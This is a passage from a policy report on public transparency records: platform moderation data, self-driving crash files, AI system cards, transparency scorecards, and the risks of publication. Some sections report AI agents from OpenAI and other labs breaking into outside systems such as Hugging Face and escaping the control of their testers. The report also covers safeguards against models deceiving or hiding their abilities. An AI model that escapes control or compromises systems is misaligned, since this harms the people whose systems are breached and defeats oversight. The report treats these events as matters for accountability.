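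Trujillo and colleagues could make these comparisons by computer because the Commission had standardised the reports. The reform therefore made errors easier to find, though many of the old ones remained.

#### Whether regulators acted

The Commission has taken action over other duties in the same law. In October 2025 it announced a preliminary view that TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It also objected to Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation decisions. Meta denies breaking the law.

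These findings did not concern errors in the database. In the Meta case, the Irish regulator had passed on dozens of user complaints, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. User complaints also helped start a German case against the online marketplace eBay in January 2026. The regulator's preliminary findings in that case included problems with the reasons eBay gave users for restricting them.

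People who complain know which post the platform removed and can explain why the decision was wrong. A researcher reading the database may be able to show that millions of records contradict each other, but cannot point to anyone whom the platform treated unfairly. If the Commission gave vetted researchers a random sample of statements along with the posts they concern, the researchers could estimate how often each platform made the wrong decision.

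### Crash reports from self-driving cars

American crash reports are a smaller set of records, but each one describes an event that other people may have seen. Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. The requirement covers robotaxis, such as Waymo's, and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA publishes the reports as downloadable files.

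Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has routinely withheld the written account. The remaining fields give the place, the speed and the injuries, but readers often can't tell from them what, if anything, the system did wrong.

Journalists and road-safety researchers have still made good use of the files. In June 2023 the Washington Post used them to count 736 crashes and 17 deaths involving Autopilot since 2019, far more than the public had known. The files don't include how many miles each company's cars have driven, so they cannot by themselves show whether one system is safer than another.

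NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash only because a vehicle was towed away. Since fewer crashes now have to be reported, a drop in reports after that date would not by itself show that driving had become safer.

In two prominent recalls, the first warning came from outside the public records. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, so nobody reading them could have learned the most important fact about the crash. Cruise recalled its 950 cars the next month, later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, and admitted in a criminal case that it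 had filed a false report.

The other case began with a media report that showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation in response in October 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported a series of similar incidents, and Waymo recalled its software that December. The cars had not hit anyone, so the incidents did not belong in the crash files. People on the street noticed them and could report them to a regulator with the power to demand a recall.

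### What the most used records have in common

Researchers and reporters have made the most use of the crash reports and the moderation database. Both require a company to report a specific event, either a car crash or the removal of a post. The company therefore has less room to argue that the rule does not apply than a New York employer deciding how much weight it gives to a score. Other people sometimes know about the event too, and may notice if a report is missing or false. Both sets of records also use the same fields for every company, so outsiders can add them up and compare them. The government registers mostly contain descriptions, which are harder to add up or compare.

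A regulator's power to act affects what happens after publication more than study of the records does. NHTSA can press a company to issue a recall, and it treats a false report as a separate offence. The moderation database has been studied more systematically than the other records here, but the clearest result so far is an improved reporting form.

Governments could fairly cheaply set a fixed point by which an AI system must be entered in their registers. Slovakia did this for contracts by making them take effect only once published. A rule that no department may pay for an AI system until its register entry is online would make it harder to leave out a system like Chinook, and outsiders could check the register against the payment records.

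## Published evaluations and incident reports from AI developers

A frontier AI developer publishes only a few long documents a year, mainly a system card for each major model and one or two safety frameworks. In 2026, several companies added incident reports. These documents are a good test of what outsiders achieve when there is not too much to read.

### Who reads them

Campaign groups are the most persistent readers of these documents. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit that calls itself an AI industry watchdog, checks whether companies keep the promises in their safety frameworks. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, does similar work. Journalists, especially at Fortune, ask the companies about these groups' findings and publish the replies.

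Public officials also read these documents. In August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites press reports and an interim technical report that Hugging Face had published.

Other readers are unpaid and use pseudonyms. Several of them critiqued METR's November report on how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 model to redraw METR's main graph in several ways. One version, with a sudden jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the data quite well. METR had estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before.

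*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments, raised a more fundamental objection, based on a public index that combines many test results into one score. On that index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. METR guessed that AI assistance explained most of Anthropic's acceleration, but Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. This is a good objection, since nobody credits AI assistants with the 2024 speed-up. Anthropic's redactions will make it hard for outsiders to settle the question.

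Other readers largely accepted the report's findings. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that, taken at face value, the report showed AI speeding up AI research much more than expected. Davidson also moved to an earlier estimate of when AI might do all of that research.

### What a reader of a system card cannot check

The system card is usually the main public evidence that a model is safe to release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies run many tests on their leading models but often describe the tests too briefly for an outsider to repeat them.

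If a company ran 20 tests for dangerous behaviour and reported 17, its card would look just like one from a company that ran 17. The three unreported tests might have been faulty, or the model might have done badly on them.

It is also hard to tell how hard the testers pushed the model. Suppose that a model has a probability p of completing a dangerous task on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is:

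1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A company that tried once could truthfully report that the model failed, but that is little reassurance if an attacker can let the model keep trying all night. Testers can also get better results by giving a model more time, better tools or more carefully written instructions.

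The model a developer tests may differ from the one it releases. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored above 25% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3 on its own puzzles, confirmed that the released model was different. Outsiders could discover this gap because they had both the test and the model. They could not have checked results from a secret test for bioweapons knowledge, or from a model that never left the company.

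Finally, a model may have seen the test questions during training and learned the answers. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Overlap inflates a model's score on a mathematics test, and it could also make a model look safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests.

### Scorecards

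Most customers and politicians will never read a system card, but they may notice that a company came last in a ranking. A group of academics led from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) produces the best-known ranking of openness. They give each company a point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing the sources of its training data. Companies can submit a report on themselves and respond to the scores.

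The newest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* came out in December 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to seek an excellent one.

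The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which exaggerates how much companies retreated. The researchers had replaced or toughened many of the indicators and added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored poorly. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall.

Some of the decline in disclosure was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral submitted reports in 2024, but the researchers had to prepare their 2025 reports for them.

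The index has led to some disclosure. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, often because the researchers had asked for it. But a company can publish how it trains its models without training them more safely, and it can earn a point by clearly describing a bad practice.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much better in the index than those that sell to the public. Business customers may demand documents before they sign a contract, which would give their suppliers a reason to write them. This is a guess, since the index includes only four such companies, but it fits what happened in Slovakia and Ukraine, where readers with money at stake made good use of the records.

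The index also goes out of date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored OpenAI on o3, Anthropic on Claude 4 and xAI on Grok 3. By December 2026 the companies had replaced all three.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies on safety instead of openness. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then graded eight companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI came top with a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. These grades cover more of what the public cares about than the Stanford index does, but they depend more on the graders' opinions.

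A third scorecard, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), assesses how well 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 documents and judged each organisation on four practices, including sharing usage information and reporting incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They found uneven progress and warned that companies and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

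### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published a kind of data that leading developers had mostly kept to themselves, and other experts were using it within days. The data measured pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. OpenAI expressed the loss as log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of pieces of text (usually words or parts of words) and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower figure means better predictions.

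OpenAI gave log-perplexity figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published METR's analysis in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data, with a bend in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. Standard scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

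METR had recently become one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, but anyone could have done this calculation with the 13 figures and a spreadsheet. The result was harder to explain. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that public information already accounted for most of the jump. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may therefore have caught up by fixing an old problem, in which case the jump would not mean that progress will stay seven times as fast.

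The user gw did not claim to have proved this, but thought METR should have included it as the default explanation that any other must improve on. That seems right, because a company catching up after a failure could produce the same 13 points as a company whose AI is speeding up its research.

On December 4 Anthropic published its own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said that labs rarely share such data and Anthropic was "responding in kind." OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree not to cross certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but objected that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also argued that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push companies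 to rely more on reinforcement learning, which loss does not reflect.

OpenAI's publication led to an independent calculation, a rival explanation and a second company's data in under two weeks. But outsiders still cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the company measured them on private code. They also cannot reliably compare the two companies' levels of loss unless both used the same text, since some text is much easier to predict. An evaluator with access to both companies, such as METR, could test their models on the same secret sample.

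### Checking OpenAI against its own promises

About a month after California's SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first prominent allegation that a company had broken the law by not following its own safety framework.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The watchdog Midas said that this level required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

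OpenAI's position was weaker than it first sounded. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the report released with the model. Calvin, the Encode lawyer, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The allegation was therefore reasonable, but it was unproved because readers cannot tell from the model's public system card whether those experts were right.

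The argument came up again after the Hugging Face break-in, in which the models responsible had reportedly worked independently for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026), Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, asked where the safeguards were now. This was a fair question about the newer models, but the break-in did not show that GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for that long in February.

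Johnston and Calvin also thought that at least one of the models had reached "critical", the framework's highest level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston acknowledged that the definition was disputable, since it referred to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. In September it rated its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, critical. There is no public evidence that the criticism influenced this rating.

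Midas's second allegation is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI said it would assess every new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign the model one of three risk tiers for each. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers, as Forlini (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

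OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and that the new document only explained how its existing practices met legal requirements. It may have assigned the tiers privately, which a reader of the system cards could not know. But anyone can see that the tiers are missing from the cards, whereas only OpenAI's staff could judge the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex. Lawmakers could let outsiders check more promises by requiring every system card to list each commitment in the company's framework and state how the company met it.

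#### What the attorney general did

In February, the California attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The formal investigation it announced in September concerned the Hugging Face break-in, though the office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

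The title page of California's November complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state wants money and a court order to make OpenAI stop the risky testing, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

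The suit makes an argument similar to Midas's, though it is not a victory for Midas, since the state had much stronger evidence in the break-in than in a disagreement over wording. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI publicly described strict controls, failed to follow its own policies and so misled its customers. A published promise may therefore matter even if nobody enforces it at the time, because a prosecutor can compare it with what the company later did.

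### One incident report leads to another

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in the third week of July 2026. Other developers soon revealed that their own models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The order of events suggests that one disclosure can prompt others.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By July 22 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| July 30 | Anthropic begins disclosing incidents involving its own models |
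| Early August | Meta confirms a similar event |
| September | Anthropic brings its total to four, and Google confirms a similar event |
| September 30 | California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI |
| November 16 | California sues and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents from months earlier that nobody had noticed at the time, according to Freedman and Hadfield (2026) in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. Meta's disclosure came within days of OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but the cause is less clear. Meta may have done the same kind of search, or reporters may have started asking questions. Google's confirmation came later, after the subject had been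 in the news for weeks, and its cause is even less certain.

Anthropic's discovery is the best evidence in AI that publishing a failure can help other developers, apart from any benefit to the general public. Anthropic read about a rival's failure, suspected that it might have the same fault and found that it did. A confidential report to a regulator would have helped Anthropic only if the regulator had passed it on.

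Freedman and Hadfield are more pessimistic. They argue that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have found them. Their argument is convincing for Anthropic, whose incidents had gone unnoticed, but less so for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's security staff had noticed the attack and could have disclosed it themselves. Freedman heads an organisation that promotes licensed outside verifiers for AI, so the two have a solution in mind.

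Public accounts also disagree about who noticed what. Freedman and Hadfield say that OpenAI reported noticing the activity as well. The state says in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Outsiders could presumably settle this with OpenAI's internal logs, but they don't have them.

The figure of more than 80 incidents comes from what OpenAI told the attorney general's office, which had the power to demand answers, not from a voluntary report. The state complains that OpenAI still refused to provide details of all the incidents and answered the subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. It also publishes short reports on some misalignment incidents, including one in which its agents compromised its own research systems.

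In early October, Duball noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Within three months, disclosure had led several public bodies to make inquiries, although California had decided that its AI law did not require a report of the original break-in. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that law, told Pho that the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill.

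### Public incident databases

Anyone studying AI failures in general has to rely on collections that outsiders maintain. The AI Incident Database, which began at the Partnership on AI in 2020, accepts reports from anyone. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event under one number. Most reports are news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news stories from around the world.

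These databases mainly contain events that a victim or a journalist noticed, such as deepfakes, chatbot scandals and crashes. They often miss failures inside a company. For example, no newspaper could have reported what Anthropic found in its logs until the company searched them. The databases probably also underrepresent languages and countries with less press coverage.

Researchers use the databases mostly to classify and count harms. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, for example, used the AI Incident Database to count 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% from the year before. The count could rise because AI is becoming more dangerous, but also because more people use AI, reporters write more about it or volunteers submit more articles. Journalists and politicians often repeat such figures as a sign of growing danger.

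To measure danger, researchers would need a rate:

incident rate = number of incidents ÷ amount of use

Readers of incident reports rarely know how much each product is used. Wan and colleagues found that usage is among the subjects companies are most secretive about. As with the American crash files, readers can therefore describe individual events but cannot tell which product is safer.

It is much harder to find a case where an entry in one of these databases led a company to fix a model. An incident has usually been in the news before it is added, so the company already knows about it. A database could do more by revealing patterns, such as the same failure in several companies' products, which a regulator could then investigate. The California experts, Bommasani and colleagues, made this argument in 2025 for an official reporting system. They thought existing regulators could deal with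 some of the harms it uncovered without new powers over AI.

California now has such a system, but Ziosi and colleagues say the state will need to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

### Standard reports and a way to object

Several groups of researchers want developers to report their tests in the same way, so that readers can compare models and notice what is missing. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on how developers report evaluations and proposes a short standard form. For each ability, the form lists the test, the score, how the testers calculated it and how they prompted the model. It has separate sections for safety tests and for outside assessments, with the outside evaluator's name and a link to the full report.

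In one worked example, Dhar and colleagues used public information to fill in a form for a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They could not fill in the metric for 6 of its 11 capability tests, and the sections for safety tests and outside assessments were empty. The blanks are useful because they show what is missing, which a reader might not notice in a long technical report with no set place for safety tests.

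A standard form would help least with tests that a company ran and then left out. Medicine faced the same problem because drug companies had an incentive to publish only the trials that went well, so in 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. AI developers could similarly file a list of planned safety tests before running them and explain any that were missing from the system card. If the details were dangerous, they could file the list with an outside evaluator. A company could still run private tests first to learn which ones its model would pass, but hiding a bad result on a test it had already listed would be harder.

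The form could also reduce confusion about which model a company tested, if the company listed the exact version and whether customers get the same safeguards. Developers change their models after release, so they would have to update the form or say when it no longer applies.

Dhar and colleagues want each report to come with a procedure for challenging it. The developer would provide a form for objections, name the team that must answer them, and publish its criteria and deadlines. If an objection was right, the developer would correct the report or run more tests. They build on earlier proposals for a standard "flaw report" that outsiders could send to AI companies, much as security researchers report faults in software.

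Such a procedure would have helped in the Midas dispute. OpenAI replied mainly through statements to Fortune, and no rule required it to address each of the group's points. A deadline and a public file of objections and answers would at least have let readers see which questions the company had avoided. DOZORRO, the Ukrainian monitoring platform, keeps such a file by uploading its letters to officials along with their replies.

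But the company would still be judging complaints about itself. Firms that lose a Ukrainian tender can complain to an authority that must rule on the complaint. In California, a member of the public who thinks a developer has broken its safety framework can only report it to the attorney general, with no guarantee of action. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create licensed verification organisations to judge whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to Freedman and Hadfield. Congress could require those organisations to answer well-founded complaints from outsiders, so that a group like Midas would get a ruling instead of a press statement.

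## Whether publication does harm

A published record that nobody reads does little harm beyond the wasted effort. Opponents of publication worry more that the wrong people, such as a rival laboratory or a competing firm, will read a record. They also worry that people will stop testing some things, or stop writing them down, if they expect others to read the records.

### Leaks

The AI Futures Project expects that its own plan would let a great deal of algorithmic progress (better methods of building and training models) reach secret projects. It has guessed how much would reach them under three arrangements.

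| Arrangement | What leaves the research data centres | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything except model weights and some of the data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Finished models, redacted reports by auditors, and researchers going home | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only, while researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot send information out | 14% |

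The group calls these very rough guesses and says its members are not security experts, but the comparison is still useful. Filtering the reports lowers the estimate by only 20 percentage points, because researchers who go home take what they have learned with them. To get down to 14%, a government would have to confine its scientists and cut them off from everyone outside. A government unwilling to do that gives up much less by publishing than the 67% suggests.

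The group accepts the leaks mainly because it fears bad regulation, but also because it thinks that keeping algorithms from a determined state is very difficult and that a secret project would be short of chips. In its scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s (a standard AI chip) at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research. A secret project has about 500,000, so even with the same algorithms it would have one two-hundredth of the computing power of the open research centres. This depends on governments finding nearly all the other chips, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could trace 98.5% of those that already exist. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the group's members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the group remains substantially uncertain.

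The shortage of chips is reassuring only while a dangerous system needs many of them. One critic, arguing with Kokotajlo online, thinks researchers will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If they published it, inspecting giant data centres would no longer protect anyone, and nobody could take the idea back. The critic would treat such research more like nuclear weapons work, with security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading it.

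Defenders of the plan reply that it is meant to get most progress from extra computing power and to steer companies towards advances that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training exercises. Kokotajlo also objected that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether a model is safe. Another participant pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew of such a method, each could secretly use it. The critic agreed that this would be very bad, and said secrecy's main benefit was delay.

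Publication would also help China, a rival of the United States. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China may want to steal model weights, algorithms, training know-how, and chips. Total research transparency would give China the algorithms and much of the know-how without any need to steal them. Even a supporter concedes, in *Total research transparency would be nice*, that the policy would mean "essentially wiping out their ludicrously valuable IP" and giving up much of the American lead over China.

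Companies used to publish much of this voluntarily. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Openness did not cause a disaster, but it did speed up the field. As the critic notes, OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on the transformer, a design that Google gave away in a research paper.

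All of this concerns algorithms, so it is a weak argument for hiding most deployment records. A list of the offices that use a model doesn't help anyone train a better one. Incident reports and evaluations fall between algorithms and deployment records, because a few of their details would help an attacker.

### Collusion

Published prices can help sellers as well as buyers. Suppose a few firms have an understanding, perhaps unspoken, to keep prices high. Each could gain by quietly offering a discount, and this temptation tends to break up the understanding. If an official bulletin reveals every discount, rivals can respond at once and cheating stops being worthwhile.

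A simple textbook model shows why speed matters. If n firms share a market equally, and one that undercuts the others takes the whole market for T periods until they notice and profits collapse for good, then cheating does not pay when:

δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n

Here δ is how much a firm values profit next quarter compared with the same profit now. For two firms to keep prices up, δ has to be at least 0.5 if the rival notices a price cut after one quarter, but at least 0.84 if noticing takes a year. Faster news therefore lets even fairly impatient firms keep prices up.

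Denmark's competition authority seems to have raised concrete prices by accident when it published them. Concrete makers posted rigid list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging more than a quarter. In October 1993 the authority decided to publish what individual plants actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete, hoping that builders would shop around. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for those grades instead rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%.

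The change was clearest around Aarhus, Denmark's second city. The first figures came out in April 1994, and by July prices at four plants serving the city had risen by 20–25%. Their prices had varied by up to 30% around the average, but ended up within about 2–4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared.

Construction was recovering at the time, so demand may have contributed. But a shortage is unlikely, because in 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more concrete than in 1994 while using only about 41% of its capacity. The price of cement, the main ingredient, fell.

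Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing. The authority held some earlier figures but refused to share them. Differences between the three regions make up for this a little. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were far apart and may have competed little even before publication. Publication would produce this pattern, but a national building boom probably would not. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996, after concluding that the gap between list and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen. Studies of American railways also found that freight rates rose after Congress made the companies disclose contract terms.

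#### When contracts carry the same risk

The danger is greatest when a few firms repeatedly sell the same standard product and can see each other's recent prices. A region that buys road salt every month from the same three suppliers is much closer to the Danish case than a city that commissions one unusual bridge. Publication can also push prices down, as it seems to have done for hospital supplies in Buenos Aires.

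The Open Contracting Partnership's *Mythbusting Confidentiality in Public Contracting*, a 2018 advocacy report, calls the fear of collusion a myth. It cites research that found disclosure shortens the life of cartels, and notes that firms in a small market already know their competitors. It also argues that the winner's name, which governments usually publish anyway, is enough for a cartel to start checking whether its members kept to their agreement. That last argument is awkward for advocates because it concedes that publishing awards can help a cartel police itself.

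According to the Open Contracting Partnership, the OECD is more cautious. It wants governments to announce the opportunity fully, keep bidders' names and offers secret until the award, and then decide how much to reveal based on the market. European law also requires public buyers to keep parts of a bid confidential. Sanchez-Graells (2022), in *More Nuanced Procurement Transparency to Protect Competition*, discusses a ruling by the EU's highest court on which parts this covers, and notes that some of the information in bids is sensitive for competition.

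Investigators need the losing bids to detect rigged tenders, as the Ukrainian analysis showed, so hiding them permanently would protect cartels too. Publishing them after a delay is a better compromise. Investigators can still find patterns in two-year-old bids, but a cartel is much harder to hold together if its members have to wait two years to discover that one of them cheated.

Total research transparency relies on the same mechanism that raised Danish concrete prices, but for a purpose its supporters consider good. AI companies that could see each other's work would have less reason to rush into risky designs, just as the concrete makers had less reason to offer discounts. Whether this helps the public depends on what the companies stop competing over. They might also see that none of their rivals was spending much on safety, and feel less pressure to spend on it themselves.

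### Less candour

The AI Futures Project lists "safety theater" as one drawback of its plan, meaning that companies might skip embarrassing research, such as tests for misbehaviour, and do safety work that looks impressive instead.

Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. Suppose that a company thinks a test has a 30% chance of finding a fault. Fixing the fault before release would save it $10 million, but bad publicity would cost $40 million. Ignoring the cost of the test itself, its expected value is:

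in private: 0.3 × 10 = $3 million

in public: 0.3 × (10 − 40) = −$9 million

The company would run the test if it could keep the result private, but not if it had to publish it. If outsiders had an 80% chance of finding the fault after release and causing the same bad publicity, however, running the test would add only a fifth of the $40 million, or $8 million. The test would then be worth 0.3 × (10 − 8) = $0.6 million, so the company would run it even if it had to publish the result.

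Publishing results while keeping the model closed to outsiders is therefore the worst combination for candour. The plan avoids this by letting anyone buy computing time and test unfinished models. A regulator could also require certain tests, but only ones that someone has already thought of.

#### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation handles embarrassing information differently. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner descended too early on approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

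The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, started a safety reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes identifying details, warns the industry about urgent hazards and puts many of the reports in a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

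This system leaves out a lot of what outside critics want. Readers can learn that crews keep confusing two runways, but not which airline trains its crews badly. They cannot check a report independently, and NASA cannot ask the reporter questions once it has removed the identifying details. Since reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often something happens.

Under such a scheme for AI, an anonymous warning after the Hugging Face break-in that some developer's agents had escaped from a test might have led Anthropic to search its own logs. But California could not have sued an anonymous company. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve, because there are so few frontier developers that a useful description of an incident might identify the company. California's planned yearly summary of incidents will keep names confidential, but a warning that comes up to a year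 late is of little use to other developers.

Aviation's confidential reporting systems mainly protect individuals who report their own mistakes, while AI incident laws mostly collect reports from companies. The closest equivalent for AI would be a body outside the regulator that takes reports from engineers and can promise them protection. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers suggests that some engineers would want one. Aviation handles serious accidents separately, with official investigators who publish detailed findings and name the airline, so near misses can be reported confidentially without keeping serious accidents secret.

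### Altered records

People may also change what they write down. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. They were recruited online from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less. The survey covered all record-keeping about these systems, most of it for internal purposes, so it is only indirect evidence about publication.

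Fifty-eight respondents said that record-keeping had changed the organisation, and fifty of them described the changes as positive. Some said that colleagues had become more careful or taken documentation more seriously.

But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. This is the most worrying kind of distortion, because the auditor would see a complete and consistent record that was false. However, this is a single anecdote, and the survey cannot show how common falsification is, since people who falsify records have a reason not to mention it.

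Surveillance of staff may explain some of the resistance. Almost half of respondents (47%) said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one complained of an "Orwellian feeling". If engineers expect managers to use a safety log against them, they will probably put less in it. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies to restrict using such records to monitor workers.

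Publication could make this worse, because engineers would also have to worry about journalists, rivals and lawyers. Total research transparency relies heavily on automatic logs, which are harder to tidy up than written reports. But the logs don't capture conversations in person, and staff will probably have more of those if they know that everything they type may become public.

### Claims of commercial harm

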